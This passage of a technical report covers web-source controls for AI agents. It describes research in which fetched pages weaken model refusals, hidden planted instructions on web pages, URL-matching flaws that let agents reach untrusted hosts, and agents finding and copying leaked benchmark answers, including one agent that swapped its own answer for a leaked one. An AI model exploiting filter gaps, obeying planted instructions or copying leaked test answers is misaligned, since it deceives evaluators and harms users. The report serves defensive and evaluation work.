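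The page accounts for most of the rise in the average score. Putting its text into the prompt, with no tool involved, raised the average from 1.80 to 2.47. Having the model fetch the page as part of the harmful request raised it a little more. The share of answers scoring 3 or above rose from 28.7% in the Control condition to 47.1% in the Agent condition.

Separating the fetch from the request lowered the score in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to a "commitment bias", in which a model that has started to act on a request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. The second message may also help by giving the model another chance to refuse, but putting an unrelated harmless exchange before the request produced only about 35% of the reduction. DEFER caused no loss of accuracy on a set of trivia questions. It is easiest to use when a user pastes a link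 or picks a document. In an ordinary search, the request determines the query, so the fetch is harder to separate from the request. Even where DEFER works, it removes only about a quarter of the rise between Control and Agent.

### When the page warns against the behaviour

In the Agent condition, even pages full of warnings raised the mean harm score, from 1.80 to 2.25, an increase of 25%. Pages that supplied what the request asked for raised it to 2.91. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it read a fire-safety trainer's advice on how staff should respond to one.

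The 25% increase may be too high. For each model, the paper also gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between reading a warning page and reading nothing. For all four Qwen models, the whole interval lies below the difference between the reported averages. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26 points rather than 0.45, which would make the increase closer to 14%. The effect looks real in the five models whose intervals exclude zero and doubtful in the other three.

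A page's subject seems to matter more than its stance on that subject. When the researchers swapped in pages on unrelated topics, the average score in the Agent condition fell to 1.72, slightly below Control. They also tested two Qwen models on warning pages in which neutral placeholders replaced the dangerous terms. The smaller model had an 83% probability of opening its answer with a refusal when it read no page, 18% when it read the original warning page, and 65% when it read the edited version, which kept the warnings.

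Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page activates knowledge the model already has. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers they examined did not appear in the page. The answers were also more harmful on subjects where the model could produce dangerous text from memory once its refusals had been removed. If they are right, excluding material from training could help in a way page filters cannot, because a model with less stored knowledge has less to activate. The experiment included no model with filtered training data, so this benefit is still a guess.

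### What the defences caught

The researchers tried several defences, most of them using Llama Guard 3, an open-weight model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Given only the page, it flagged 18.8% of the warning pages and 39.4% of the pages that supplied what the request asked for. A stricter filter might catch more of the pages that supplied it, but blocking the warning pages as well would block safety advice and fact-checks.

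Giving the model a summary instead of the whole page lowered the mean harm score from 0.86 above Control to 0.58 above. Giving it only the passages that best matched the request did not lower the score, which was 0.88 above Control, presumably because those passages are the most relevant ones.

Checking the finished answer worked better. It removed most of the harm, cutting the share of answers with a score of 3 or above to 5.1% in the Agent condition and 3.6% in Control. But its false positive rate was 21% to 25%, which few deployers would accept for an assistant that mostly handles ordinary questions.

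The strongest result came from showing Llama Guard the request and the page together. It stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, it stopped only 35.0%. Its decisions evidently depended more on the request than on the page. A deployer who screens each page separately, without the user's request, loses much of this protection.

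### How far the results carry over

Most of the models in both studies were small, and larger commercial systems were less affected. Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed or hosted models. Warning pages raised the harm score of all six, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model. The largest increase was 0.61, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separating the fetch from the request had an even less consistent effect, and it made DeepSeek-V3's answers worse. Nearly all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a deployer using a newer one should test for the effect rather than assume a known rate.

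Language models did the grading in both studies, and people checked it. In AgentREVEAL, two human annotators rescored 400 answers. GPT-4o's agreement with one of them was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, close to the 0.79 between the two annotators. This makes the comparisons between conditions fairly trustworthy, but the exact scores less so. The warning pages also differed from the helpful ones in length, authority and other respects, so attitude may not explain the whole difference in their effects. All the pages were in English.

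The main AgentREVEAL tests gave the model a page's address, so they don't show whether it would have searched on its own. A separate test supplied only the harmful request and a search tool. Ten of 11 models used the tool on at least 5% of the requests, and six used it on at least 26.7%. A model that refuses before searching never reaches the page, so the weakening matters most for models that search before deciding whether to refuse.

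Blocking "bad" sites leaves most of this problem in place. It may remove the pages most helpful to a harmful request, which produced the highest scores, but a fire-safety guide, a fact-check or a Wikipedia article can still weaken a refusal, and a careful deployer would put such pages on an allowlist. To block every page relevant to a harmful request, a deployer would have to know that the request is harmful, and could then decline it without searching.

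## Choosing which sources to allow or block

A source filter is useful against pages that can be identified by their address, such as the sites of a propaganda network or a known copy of a test. It can't stop a fire-safety guide from weakening a model's refusal. The deployer has to decide how much of the web to leave open, then apply that decision to every route by which a page can reach the model.

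### Six policies, from strictest to loosest

| Policy | What it stops | What it misses | Who maintains it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | Every page the model would have looked up | Text that users paste or upload | Nobody | Writing, mathematics, confidential files |
| Fixed document store | Everything that nobody has loaded | Errors and planted text in the loaded documents | Staff who know the subject | Customer support, internal rules and manuals |
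| Allowlist | Every site not on the list | Bad pages on listed sites | The deployer, who adds sites as users need them | Narrow subjects, high-stakes uses |
| Blocked categories | Sites of a chosen type, such as adult sites | Unclassified sites, and bad pages in permitted categories | Usually the vendor | Browser agents for general office work |
| Blocklist | Named sites, or results containing listed phrases | New sites, copies elsewhere, reworded text | The deployer, continually | Known propaganda networks, known copies of a test |
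| Open access | Nothing | Every unwanted page | Nobody | Low-stakes research that a person checks |

Turning web access off is the simplest policy to enforce. In OpenAI's interface for building agents, web search is off unless the developer adds it, and OpenAI notes that asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it on. An assistant without web access can't know current details such as this year's heat pump grant, so its deployer should instruct it to say that it doesn't know.

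A document store could hold the ministry's page about the grant. If the amount changes and nobody replaces the page, the assistant will give the old figure and cite an official source for it. Someone therefore has to be responsible for keeping each document current.

With an allowlist, the site owners keep the content up to date. The list for a heat pump assistant might include the websites of the ministry, the energy regulator and the local councils. An allowlist is a sensible starting point for high-stakes deployments, meaning those in which one bad output or action causes serious or irreversible harm. Anthropic similarly advises companies using Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser, to start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it over time.

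One reason to start with a strict allowlist is that its mistakes are easier to notice. If the list is too short, the assistant can't answer some questions and users complain. A blocklist that is too short is harder to spot, because the assistant still answers and an answer based on a bad page may look normal. Some sites on the allowlist may still block AI visitors.

Blocking by category saves the deployer from judging sites one at a time. Claude in Chrome blocks adult sites and known pirated-content sites, though Anthropic says it has probably not caught every site in these categories. The extension now asks the user's permission before opening a financial site, whereas in its 2025 pilot Anthropic blocked financial services outright. Blocking these categories does little to stop false claims or planted instructions, which can appear on any kind of site.

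A blocklist needs the most upkeep, and it can become too long for the product that uses it. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 285 hosts in one web archive. OpenAI accepts up to 100 blocked domains in a request, so a list of all 285 hosts wouldn't fit unless many of them shared a parent domain. Anthropic doesn't publish a maximum for its search tool, but warns that a long list can make a search request too large to run.

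A blocklist can also contain phrases, which the software looks for in the query or in each result's address, title and extract. For example, a tester might block any result that names the test. Phrases can catch copies of blocked pages at unfamiliar addresses, but they also catch harmless pages on the same subject, as Khodayari and colleagues found.

Open access is usually the default when a developer adds a search tool. It suits research in which a person reads the sources before anything irreversible happens, and it is the only policy that doesn't block some useful pages.

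A deployer can use different policies for different parts of a job. OpenAI advises developers whose research involves private records to search the public web in one request and look up the records in another. The model then has no access to the records while it reads web pages that may contain planted instructions. An assistant could also check its document store first and search allowlisted sites only when the store has no answer.

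### Limits by date

A source filter can also block pages published outside a chosen period. A deployer might exclude pages written before this year about the heat pump grant, because the amounts in them are out of date. Someone testing whether a model can predict events instead needs to exclude every page written after the events took place.

*Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested how limiting search results by date affects an agent. The researchers took the abstracts of papers that reported scientific breakthroughs, hid half or three-quarters of the words, and asked the agent to fill the gaps using Google searches. The searches returned only material from before a cut-off, set at three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. Moving the cut-off changed how closely the completed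 abstract matched the original, and the effect was weaker in more capable models.

In a second test, the agent chose among search tools that each covered a single year. For papers from 2015 with half the words hidden, telling GPT-4-turbo to reason step by step raised its similarity score from 0.783 to 0.859, where 1 is a perfect match. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 0.794 to 0.607. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems. A date limit still removes some results and moves others up the list.

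Date limits work only if the dates are accurate. Someone may have edited an old page last week, and a site can put a false date on a new one. Anthropic's search tool reports when a site was last updated, which isn't always when the author wrote the text. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a date limit among the settings of its hosted search. A deployer who uses Anthropic's tool can see the age of each result, but in an ordinary search only after the model has received it. To enforce a date limit, a deployer needs a search service that accepts one, or their own software to filter results before they reach the model.

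### Matching an address to a rule

A list of sites works only if the software can identify which site an address belongs to. In docs.example.com/grants/2026, the domain is example.com, "docs" marks a subdomain, and the part after the first slash is the path. The owner of a domain controls all its subdomains, so the software has to read the part before the slash from right to left.

First, the software puts the address into a standard form, because a blocked page could otherwise get through under a different spelling. It separates the site's name from the path, converts the name to lower case, and removes any port number or final dot. It also decodes escaped characters in the path and applies any instruction to go up a folder.

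Letters from other alphabets can make one domain look like another. Anthropic gives the example of a domain that looks like amazon.com but begins with the Cyrillic letter "а". Software treats this as a different site, so a blocklist that names the real site will miss it. An allowlist will block it unless an administrator has copied the imitation into the list by mistake. Anthropic recommends using only ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation) where possible and checking lists regularly for suspicious characters.

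Next, the software compares the name with each entry on the list. The table shows how a rule for example.com and its subdomains should treat five addresses.

| Address | Covered by the rule? | A faulty check that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| example.com/grants | Yes | Comparing the whole address, including the path, with the entry |
| docs.example.com | Yes | Accepting only the exact name |
| notexample.com | No | Checking only that the name ends in "example.com" |
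| example.com.attacker.example | No | Checking only that the name starts with "example.com" |
| example.com@attacker.example | No | Treating the text before the @ sign, which is a user name, as the site |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had the flaw described in the fourth row. According to *CVE-2026-24052*, an entry in the security company Sonatype's catalogue of software flaws, the program checked only whether an address began with the name of a trusted site. An attacker could have registered a longer name that began the same way, and Claude Code might have sent requests there without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

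The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In the tools Anthropic runs for developers, example.com covers every subdomain, and the software rejects \*.example.com as invalid, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. In the company's desktop application, \*.example.com covers the subdomains but not example.com itself, so an administrator who wants both has to list both. Copying a list from one product to the other can therefore change which sites it covers.

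Anthropic's search and fetch tools handle paths differently. In the search tool, an entry for example.com/blog covers everything under that path. The fetch tool compares only domains, and an entry that includes a path never matches. If a deployer blocks example.com/forum in both tools, the forum disappears from the search results but the model can still open its pages. If a deployer allows only example.com/docs in both, the model can read extracts from those pages in the search results but can't open them. According to an earlier version of the fetch tool's guide, the tool supported paths, so an old list may contain entries that have no effect.

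The software has to repeat the check whenever a site redirects the request to another address. Link shorteners work by redirection, and an ordinary page on a permitted site can redirect too. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, a guide for administrators of its desktop application, says that the application checks each redirect target before sending the request. When a redirect leads to a different host, Docker's fetch tool, which also has an allowlist, drops any headers the operator attached, since they may contain passwords or access keys.

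A blocked page may also be available at another address. A web archive serves copies from its own domain, with the original address in the path, and translation services often do something similar. A filter has to extract the original address and check that too, or block the archive altogether. Search extracts and cached copies need the same check, because a blocked page does the same harm when it is read from a cache. Text that a user pastes has no address to check, so only a content filter can screen it.

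A deployer should also check that a vendor's filter works as documented. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that blocked domains had appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. The number ranged from 5 to 65 across runs. Another participant couldn't reproduce the problem, and the user didn't see it again in two or three later runs, so it remains unconfirmed. The user could check for it because OpenAI can return a list of every address the model consulted.

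### Sites with many authors

A rule about a domain treats everything on it alike. This works for a ministry's website, where one organisation controls the text, but works badly for forums, code repositories and document-sharing services, where anyone with an account can publish. A code-hosting site may hold both the official manual for a piece of software and a comment that a stranger posted this morning. If the domain is allowed, the model can read both, and if it is blocked, the model can't read the manual there.

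OpenAI's documentation contains a sample request about a diabetes drug. The request allows five medical sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That is reasonable for a medical question, but a forum may have the only answer to a question about an obscure programming error.

Some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, so a deployer can allow only the subdomain it needs. Listing the company's own domain would admit every customer's pages, because an entry usually covers all subdomains. Other sites give each account or project its own path, and some products let a deployer allow a single path. Neither rule separates the owner's text from comments that visitors leave on the same page.

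Sites with many authors also weaken the protection an allowlist offers against data theft. Willison considers Anthropic's allowlist a much stronger defence than its limit on which addresses the model may fetch, provided that nobody can use the listed domains to receive stolen data. An attacker with an account on a listed site may be able to do so if the site shows account holders what visitors have requested or submitted. A planted instruction could then make the model send private details to a page that the allowlist permits.

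If a deployer needs only a few pages from such a site, it can have someone review them and copy them into a document store. If it needs the whole site, a source filter isn't enough, and the deployer also has to screen the text.

### Product controls in late 2026

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic let deployers control sources, but the defaults varied a good deal from one product to another.

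| Product | Controls on sources | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted web search | Up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains; live or stored pages | Live pages, no domain filter |
| OpenAI's interface for agents | Up to 100 allowed domains; live, cached or disabled search | Off until the developer adds it, then live with no domain filter |
| Anthropic's hosted search and fetch tools | Allowed or blocked domains, but not both in one request | Developers add the tools themselves, except in Managed Agents, where search is already on |
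| Claude Desktop with another company's servers | Allowlist for page fetches and shell commands | Fetches can reach only the company that hosts the model |
| Claude in Chrome | Administrator's allowlist and blocklist; some categories closed | On for Team plans, off for Enterprise plans |
| Claude for Government | Up to 200 allowed hosts for fetches and shell commands | Anthropic's default setting until the agency saves a list |

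Older versions of a tool may lack these controls. OpenAI still accepts requests for its earlier "preview" search tool, which doesn't support domain filters and fetches live pages even when the developer has asked for stored pages only. OpenAI's older chat interface also has no domain filters or live-access setting, so a deployer has to move to the newer interface to limit sources.

Anthropic's hosted tools return an error when a request contains both an allowlist and a blocklist. A deployer therefore can't allow a university's site and block its student forum, and has to list the acceptable subdomains instead. Claude in Chrome accepts both lists, and a site on the blocklist stays blocked regardless of other settings.

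Administrators can stop employees from loosening some of these rules. In Claude Code, the settings an organisation sends to its developers' machines override the developers' own, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*. In a few security-related cases, a developer's stricter setting still applies. For the hosted tools, a request can narrow the organisation's domain list but can't widen it, according to notes on Anthropic's documentation by a developer called spinchange.

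Administrators also need to know which browsers their staff's assistants can use. Anthropic's Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks, is getting a built-in browser in its desktop application. Administrators manage this browser separately from the Chrome extension, so turning off the extension doesn't turn off the built-in browser. The built-in browser is off by default on Enterprise plans. According to OpenAI's help pages, the company has shut down its separate Atlas browser, so old instructions for managing Atlas no longer apply.

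Some products have stricter modes for sensitive work. Under Claude Desktop's recommended "locked down" profile, an administrator can disable web search and page fetching and leave the allowlist empty. The agent can then still work on local files but can't reach the public internet from inside its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can access). OpenAI's cached search is less restrictive. It makes a page planted an hour ago less likely to reach the model, but a saved copy can still contain false claims or planted instructions. OpenAI also applies a "watch mode" on certain sites to ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for its user. The agent can use those sites only under the user's supervision, which helps prevent wrong clicks, but the user won't see hidden text.

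### Enforcing the rule outside the model

A deployer could put the list of sites in the system prompt and ask the model to follow it. The model would usually comply, but it might lose track of the rule in a long conversation, misread an address or obey a page that contradicts the rule. In its guide to Claude for Government's settings, Anthropic says an organisation's instructions guide Claude's responses but are "not an enforced restriction".

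The software that carries out a model's requests should enforce any rule about which sites the model can read. When Claude uses the fetch tool in Claude Desktop with another company's servers, it can supply only an address, without login details or other data. The application checks each address against the allowlist and refuses any that isn't on it, even if a page persuades the model to request it.

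The software also needs a rule for what to do when a check fails to run. Claude Code refuses to fetch a page if the server that checks domains against Anthropic's blocklist doesn't respond. This is the safe choice, but an organisation whose network can't reach that server has to turn the check off before anyone can fetch a page. Cowork doesn't make this check.

Limiting one tool does little if the agent has another way onto the network. A programming agent can usually run shell commands, which can download a page that the fetch tool has blocked. Claude Desktop therefore applies its allowlist to shell commands in the sandbox as well as to fetches. The list doesn't cover web search, which runs elsewhere, or connectors, which link the agent to services such as email and company databases. An administrator who allows fetching from only one site may therefore still let in search extracts from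 thousands of others.

Claude Desktop lets an organisation set up its own search server, which can remove unwanted sources from the results before they reach the model. The server receives the query and returns a title, address and extract for each result. The application uses at most ten results and cuts each extract to 600 characters, so one search adds at most 6,000 characters of extracts to the context. The server has to reply within 15 seconds, which limits how much checking it can do.

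Exceptions can reopen routes the administrator meant to close. Programming agents often need package registries, the public sites from which developers download shared code, and the Claude for Government settings include an option that adds these to the allowlist. Registries have many authors, and a package's description can contain planted instructions, just as any other web page can. If the administrator allows every host and leaves the default setting for workspace folders, Claude Desktop on macOS and Linux no longer turns on the sandbox for shell commands in programming sessions.

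The safest arrangement lets the agent's machine connect to the outside only through a gateway that applies the list, so even a tool the administrator forgot about cannot bypass the list. The gateway can also fail, so a deployer needs to monitor the connections that leave the machine as well as the requests the filter refuses.

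## How well source blocking has worked on leaked test answers

Search-time contamination happens when a model under test finds the test's questions or answers on the web. The effect of blocking sources is easier to measure here than with a propaganda network, where nobody knows what the model would have read and answered without the block. Testers have the questions and the answer key, so they know exactly which text the model must not read and can search the record of each run for it. They can also block a source, ask the same questions again and compare the scores.

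### Blocking Hugging Face

In August 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published *Search-Time Data Contamination*, which describes an experiment with a blocked source. They tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company whose programming interface let the researchers allow or block sites and limit results by date. The agents took three public tests: Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level science questions that each agent answered four times.

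The leaked answers were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their datasets there, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. The researchers counted an answer as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the test's name or abbreviation.

| Test | Contaminated answers, by agent | Accuracy compared with uncontaminated answers |
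|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% for all three | Over 10% higher for Sonar Pro, 20% higher for Sonar Deep Research |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% | About 7% higher for two agents, 1.3% higher for Sonar Deep Research |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% | No higher, and sometimes lower |

Han and colleagues put the contamination rate at about 3%, which matches Humanity's Last Exam, but the rate across all three tests was closer to 2% (543 of 25,719 usable answers). They didn't confirm that a page contained the right answer, and they missed copies on all other sites. For Humanity's Last Exam they searched for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", so they could have counted a sports dataset by mistake. The logs do show agents copying, though. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and submitted that one instead.

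The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Han and colleagues don't say whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If accuracy started at 40%, for example, it would drop to 34% in the first case and 25% in the second. They probably mean percentage points, because their chart's caption calls the result an "accuracy difference" and they use a plain percent sign elsewhere for the gap between two models' scores.

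On either reading, the effect on a whole test is small. For Humanity's Last Exam, a fall of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a point:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5

A relative fall would lower the score by less. Han and colleagues point out that one percentage point can change the ranking of leading models on this test, so half a point could matter when scores are close. But half a point explains very little of the agents' gain from searching, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score.

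Blocking Hugging Face also removes any legitimate help the site offers, which could explain some of the fall in scores, but probably not much. The agents scored much lower when they could search only Hugging Face than when they could search the wider web for pages from before each test's release.

That date-limited search also suggested that answers had leaked elsewhere. It lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA compared with an unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Copies of a test can only appear after the test is published, so later pages had probably been helping the agents, whether they were copies, papers quoting sample questions or discussions of the answers. The drop in scores doesn't measure these leaks, however, because a date limit also removes new research that a model could fairly use, and Perplexity's filter relied on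 date information that some pages lacked.

### Three grades of leakage

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) looked for leaked answers beyond Hugging Face. Deep research agents carry out long chains of searches before they answer, which gives them more chances to find a leak. The researchers mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, where some of them work, partly because they could inspect its every search, page and reasoning step. They gave it six sets of medical and scientific questions and looked for three kinds of leak.

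| Kind of leak | What the agent finds | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests test material | Software compared the address with a list of patterns, such as dataset names and exam-preparation sites |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Software found the longest run of text shared with the question and divided it by the question's length |
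| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the correct answer | Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether the page paired the exact question with the right answer |

A metadata match is weak evidence of a leak because the patterns include all of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and any address containing "question" or "test". The answer detector is much more reliable. When people checked it on 160 questions from the Medbullets test, it had found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On another test, MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real, so the counts below are more likely to be too low than too high.

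| Test | Questions | Questions whose answer the agent retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums copy them freely. Wang and colleagues used only the longer half of the questions, so the figure of nearly a quarter may not hold for the whole test. The newer tests leaked less, but some answers to MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam, both from 2025, were already on the web.

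Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This matches the result for the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Tongyi scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions without a metadata match. Leaked answers can't explain the whole gap, because the agent retrieved only three of them. Getting all three questions wrong would have lowered its score by only 3 ÷ 149, or 2.0 points. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the agent saw a suspicious address but the detector found no answer. Those questions may have been easier for the agent.

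Even on MedMCQA, leaked answers probably inflated scores only modestly. Leaving out all 507 questions with leaked answers lowers Tongyi's score from about 87% to about 85%. The agent got most of the other questions right without a leak, so it could often have worked out the leaked answers itself.

The researchers also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 questions of MedQA. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu Deep Research for none. Tongyi's rate on the full test was under 3%, so the leak rate evidently depends a lot on the agent and its search engine. The leaks could have raised Gemini's score only slightly, since it got 97 questions right without search and 99 with it.

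Valyu appears to search a curated set of sources, including PubMed, a database of medical research. This may have kept it away from copied exam questions. But when Wang and colleagues gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles, most of them leaked (78% according to the paper's main text, 65% according to its appendix). Curated sources therefore help only when the test doesn't come from one of them.

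### Why a rerun is better evidence

Most of the inflation estimates in the medical study come from comparing questions that had a leak with questions that didn't. Wang and colleagues assume that the two groups are equally difficult, but their results cast doubt on this. On MedQA, Tongyi answered 88.0% of questions correctly when it had seen a suspicious address and 92.8% when it hadn't. The pattern on MedMCQA was similar. One likely reason is that an agent keeps searching when unsure, so it comes across more suspicious pages on hard questions. The opposite bias is also possible if well-known exam questions are both easier and more widely copied.

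A rerun with the source blocked avoids this problem because it uses the same questions. When Han and colleagues compared contaminated with uncontaminated answers on GPQA, the leaks seemed to make no difference. But when they blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, Sonar Deep Research did worse, so it had been benefiting from the leaks.

An agent may search differently on a rerun, and its answer can change by chance. Each agent had only about 80 contaminated questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so one changed answer moves the result by more than one percentage point. Testers can reduce this noise by running each version several times.

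Wang and colleagues followed individual questions from one step to the next, but did not rerun them with the leaking sites blocked. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. These figures exaggerate the jump because the researchers counted a step with no answer as wrong. But after a match on metadata alone, accuracy fell from 28% to 17%, so the extra step doesn't fully explain the rise, and the leaked answer almost certainly changed what the agent wrote.

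### Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns

Anthropic has published BrowseComp scores from before and after it updated a blocklist. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. It measures search skill, so testers can't prevent leaks by turning search off. They have to block the leaked answers and leave the rest of the web open.

In March 2026 Anthropic revised the BrowseComp results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a long document on the model's abilities and safety. An improved detection system had found that some correct answers came from leaked test material instead of the intended research. In a run where several agents worked together on each problem, it flagged 11 such answers. Anthropic added to its blocklist and reran the 11 problems, and the model got eight of them right again. The loss of three correct answers lowered the score from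 86.81% to 86.57%:

3 ÷ 1,266 ≈ 0.24 percentage points

If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong without a rerun, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points, to 85.94%. It did this for the single-agent run, where the new system flagged three more answers and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking a flagged answer wrong avoids a rerun, but it assumes that the model could not have found the answer fairly. This was probably false for most of the flagged problems in the multi-agent run.

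The model may still have used leaked answers in some of its eight repeated successes. Anthropic says it had removed the leaks before the rerun, but the model could have found another copy that neither the blocklist nor the detection system recognised. The three losses may also be partly bad luck. Anthropic reran only answers that had been correct, so chance could lower the score but not raise it.

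Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores lower on BrowseComp, seems to have depended more on the leaks. Anthropic flagged 11 answers in its multi-agent run too, and only five were still correct after the update and rerun. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, which corresponds to seven problems instead of the expected six. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers 11 problems for each model, but a weaker model does have more to gain from finding an answer it couldn't have worked out.

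### From blocked addresses to blocked phrases

Anthropic also used a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam. For Claude Opus 4.6, the software checked every address against a list of 27 patterns during both searching and fetching. Another Claude model then read the transcripts of all the runs and flagged possible leaks. People reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. In February 2026 an improved review found three more cases that the blocklist and the first review had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

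Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that the list had doubled to 54 patterns by July. The additions include a site that republishes the contents of Hugging Face, a saved page in a web archive, several code repositories and part of the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic also broadened some patterns. The earlier list had three addresses for the paper that introduced the test, all on one site. The new list replaces them with the paper's identification number, so it also blocks copies on other sites that include the number in their addresses.

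For BrowseComp, Anthropic also added a rule that blocks any search result or fetched page whose text contains "browsecomp", regardless of capitalization. Unlike the address list, this rule can catch copies that nobody has found yet. It also blocks news stories and research papers that only mention the test, but this does little harm because a model doesn't need to read about BrowseComp to answer its questions.

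The phrase rule fails if a page reproduces a question without naming the test, or shows the name only in an image. People who repost tests sometimes remove identifying text. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA included canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that help developers find copies of a test and keep them out of training data, but Han and colleagues found reposted copies with the strings removed. A tester can guard against this by searching retrieved pages for the wording of the questions as well as the test's name.

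Anthropic doesn't report how many leaks the phrase rule stopped, so the rule's advantage over a longer address list is plausible but unmeasured. Anthropic also kept checking for leaks after blocking. A Claude model and an automated program scanned the finished multi-agent BrowseComp runs, and Anthropic counted every flagged answer as wrong.

Han and colleagues likewise recommend several layers of filtering, followed by an audit of what the agent retrieved. Wang and colleagues would go further and have every agent search the same closed collection of documents. This would keep out leaks on the live web and make comparisons between models fairer, as long as someone has removed the test from the collection. However, the score would be a poorer measure of how well an agent handles the open web.

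### What carries over to other unwanted pages

A deployer trying to block false claims or dangerous instructions will have the same trouble with copies. The Hugging Face experiment suggests that blocking a major host is still worthwhile, but the deployer has to keep looking for copies elsewhere.

Leaked answers are harder to block in long searches. On MedMCQA, Tongyi retrieved a leaked answer in only 2.3% of its steps, but it took about 16 steps per question and found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. A filter that rarely misses an unwanted page can therefore still let one into many long tasks. A deployer who has tested a filter on single searches should test it again on the longest tasks the agent will do.

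Finding a page that has a test question but no answer can be a sign that an agent is more likely to find the answer later. On four of the medical tests, an agent that had found such a page was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at each later step as one that hadn't. This doesn't prove that one page led to the other, since a widely copied question would produce the same pattern. Either way, software could respond to such a page by applying a stricter filter for the rest of the task. For other kinds of unwanted material, the warning sign might be a link to a blocked site or a page that quotes from one.

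Overblocking does less harm in testing than in ordinary use. Anthropic could block all of Hugging Face and several study-help sites because few of the test questions depend on them. An assistant for programmers or students would be much less useful without those sites.

Leaked test answers are also easier to identify than false claims or hazardous facts, because the questions don't change, the correct answers are on file, and the test often has a distinctive name. A false claim can be worded in any number of ways, and hazardous facts can appear in textbooks and papers that aren't copies of one another. Most people who repost a test aren't trying to get past a filter, whereas a propagandist can register a new domain as soon as a blocklist includes the old one. Success rates from benchmark testing therefore probably overstate how well blocking works against material that someone is trying to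 put in front of a model.

A tester can also correct a mistake after the run by marking an answer wrong or repeating the question. The three Opus 4.6 answers that failed on the rerun lowered the score by a quarter of a percentage point, and Anthropic revised the document. But if an agent has already submitted a grant application based on a false page, finding that page in the logs won't undo the submission.

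## Screening the text of a page before the model reads it

A content filter can catch what a source filter misses, such as a hostile comment beneath a software manual or a blocked page copied to a new address. It also makes mistakes, such as blocking a tutorial on prompt injection because the tutorial quotes an example.

### From a page to a decision

The filter first extracts the page's text. It needs to extract at least everything the model will receive, because an attacker can use any part the filter doesn't read. If the model works from screenshots, the filter has to read images too. If the model receives only plain text, the filter can ignore images, but it should still check the page's formatting for signs of hidden text.

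Khodayari and colleagues opened pages in an automated browser and measured how each planted instruction would look to a visitor. In 2,397 cases the text was too close in colour to its background, in 1,860 another element covered it, and in 1,358 the letters were at most one pixel high, with some cases counted more than once. Only 281 used the ordinary commands for hiding an element, so a filter that checks only for those commands will miss most hidden instructions. For this fuller check, the researchers gave each page 30 seconds to finish loading, which is too long for most live requests.

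Much hidden text is harmless, such as collapsed menus and labels for blind visitors' screen readers, so removing hidden text is usually better than refusing the whole page.

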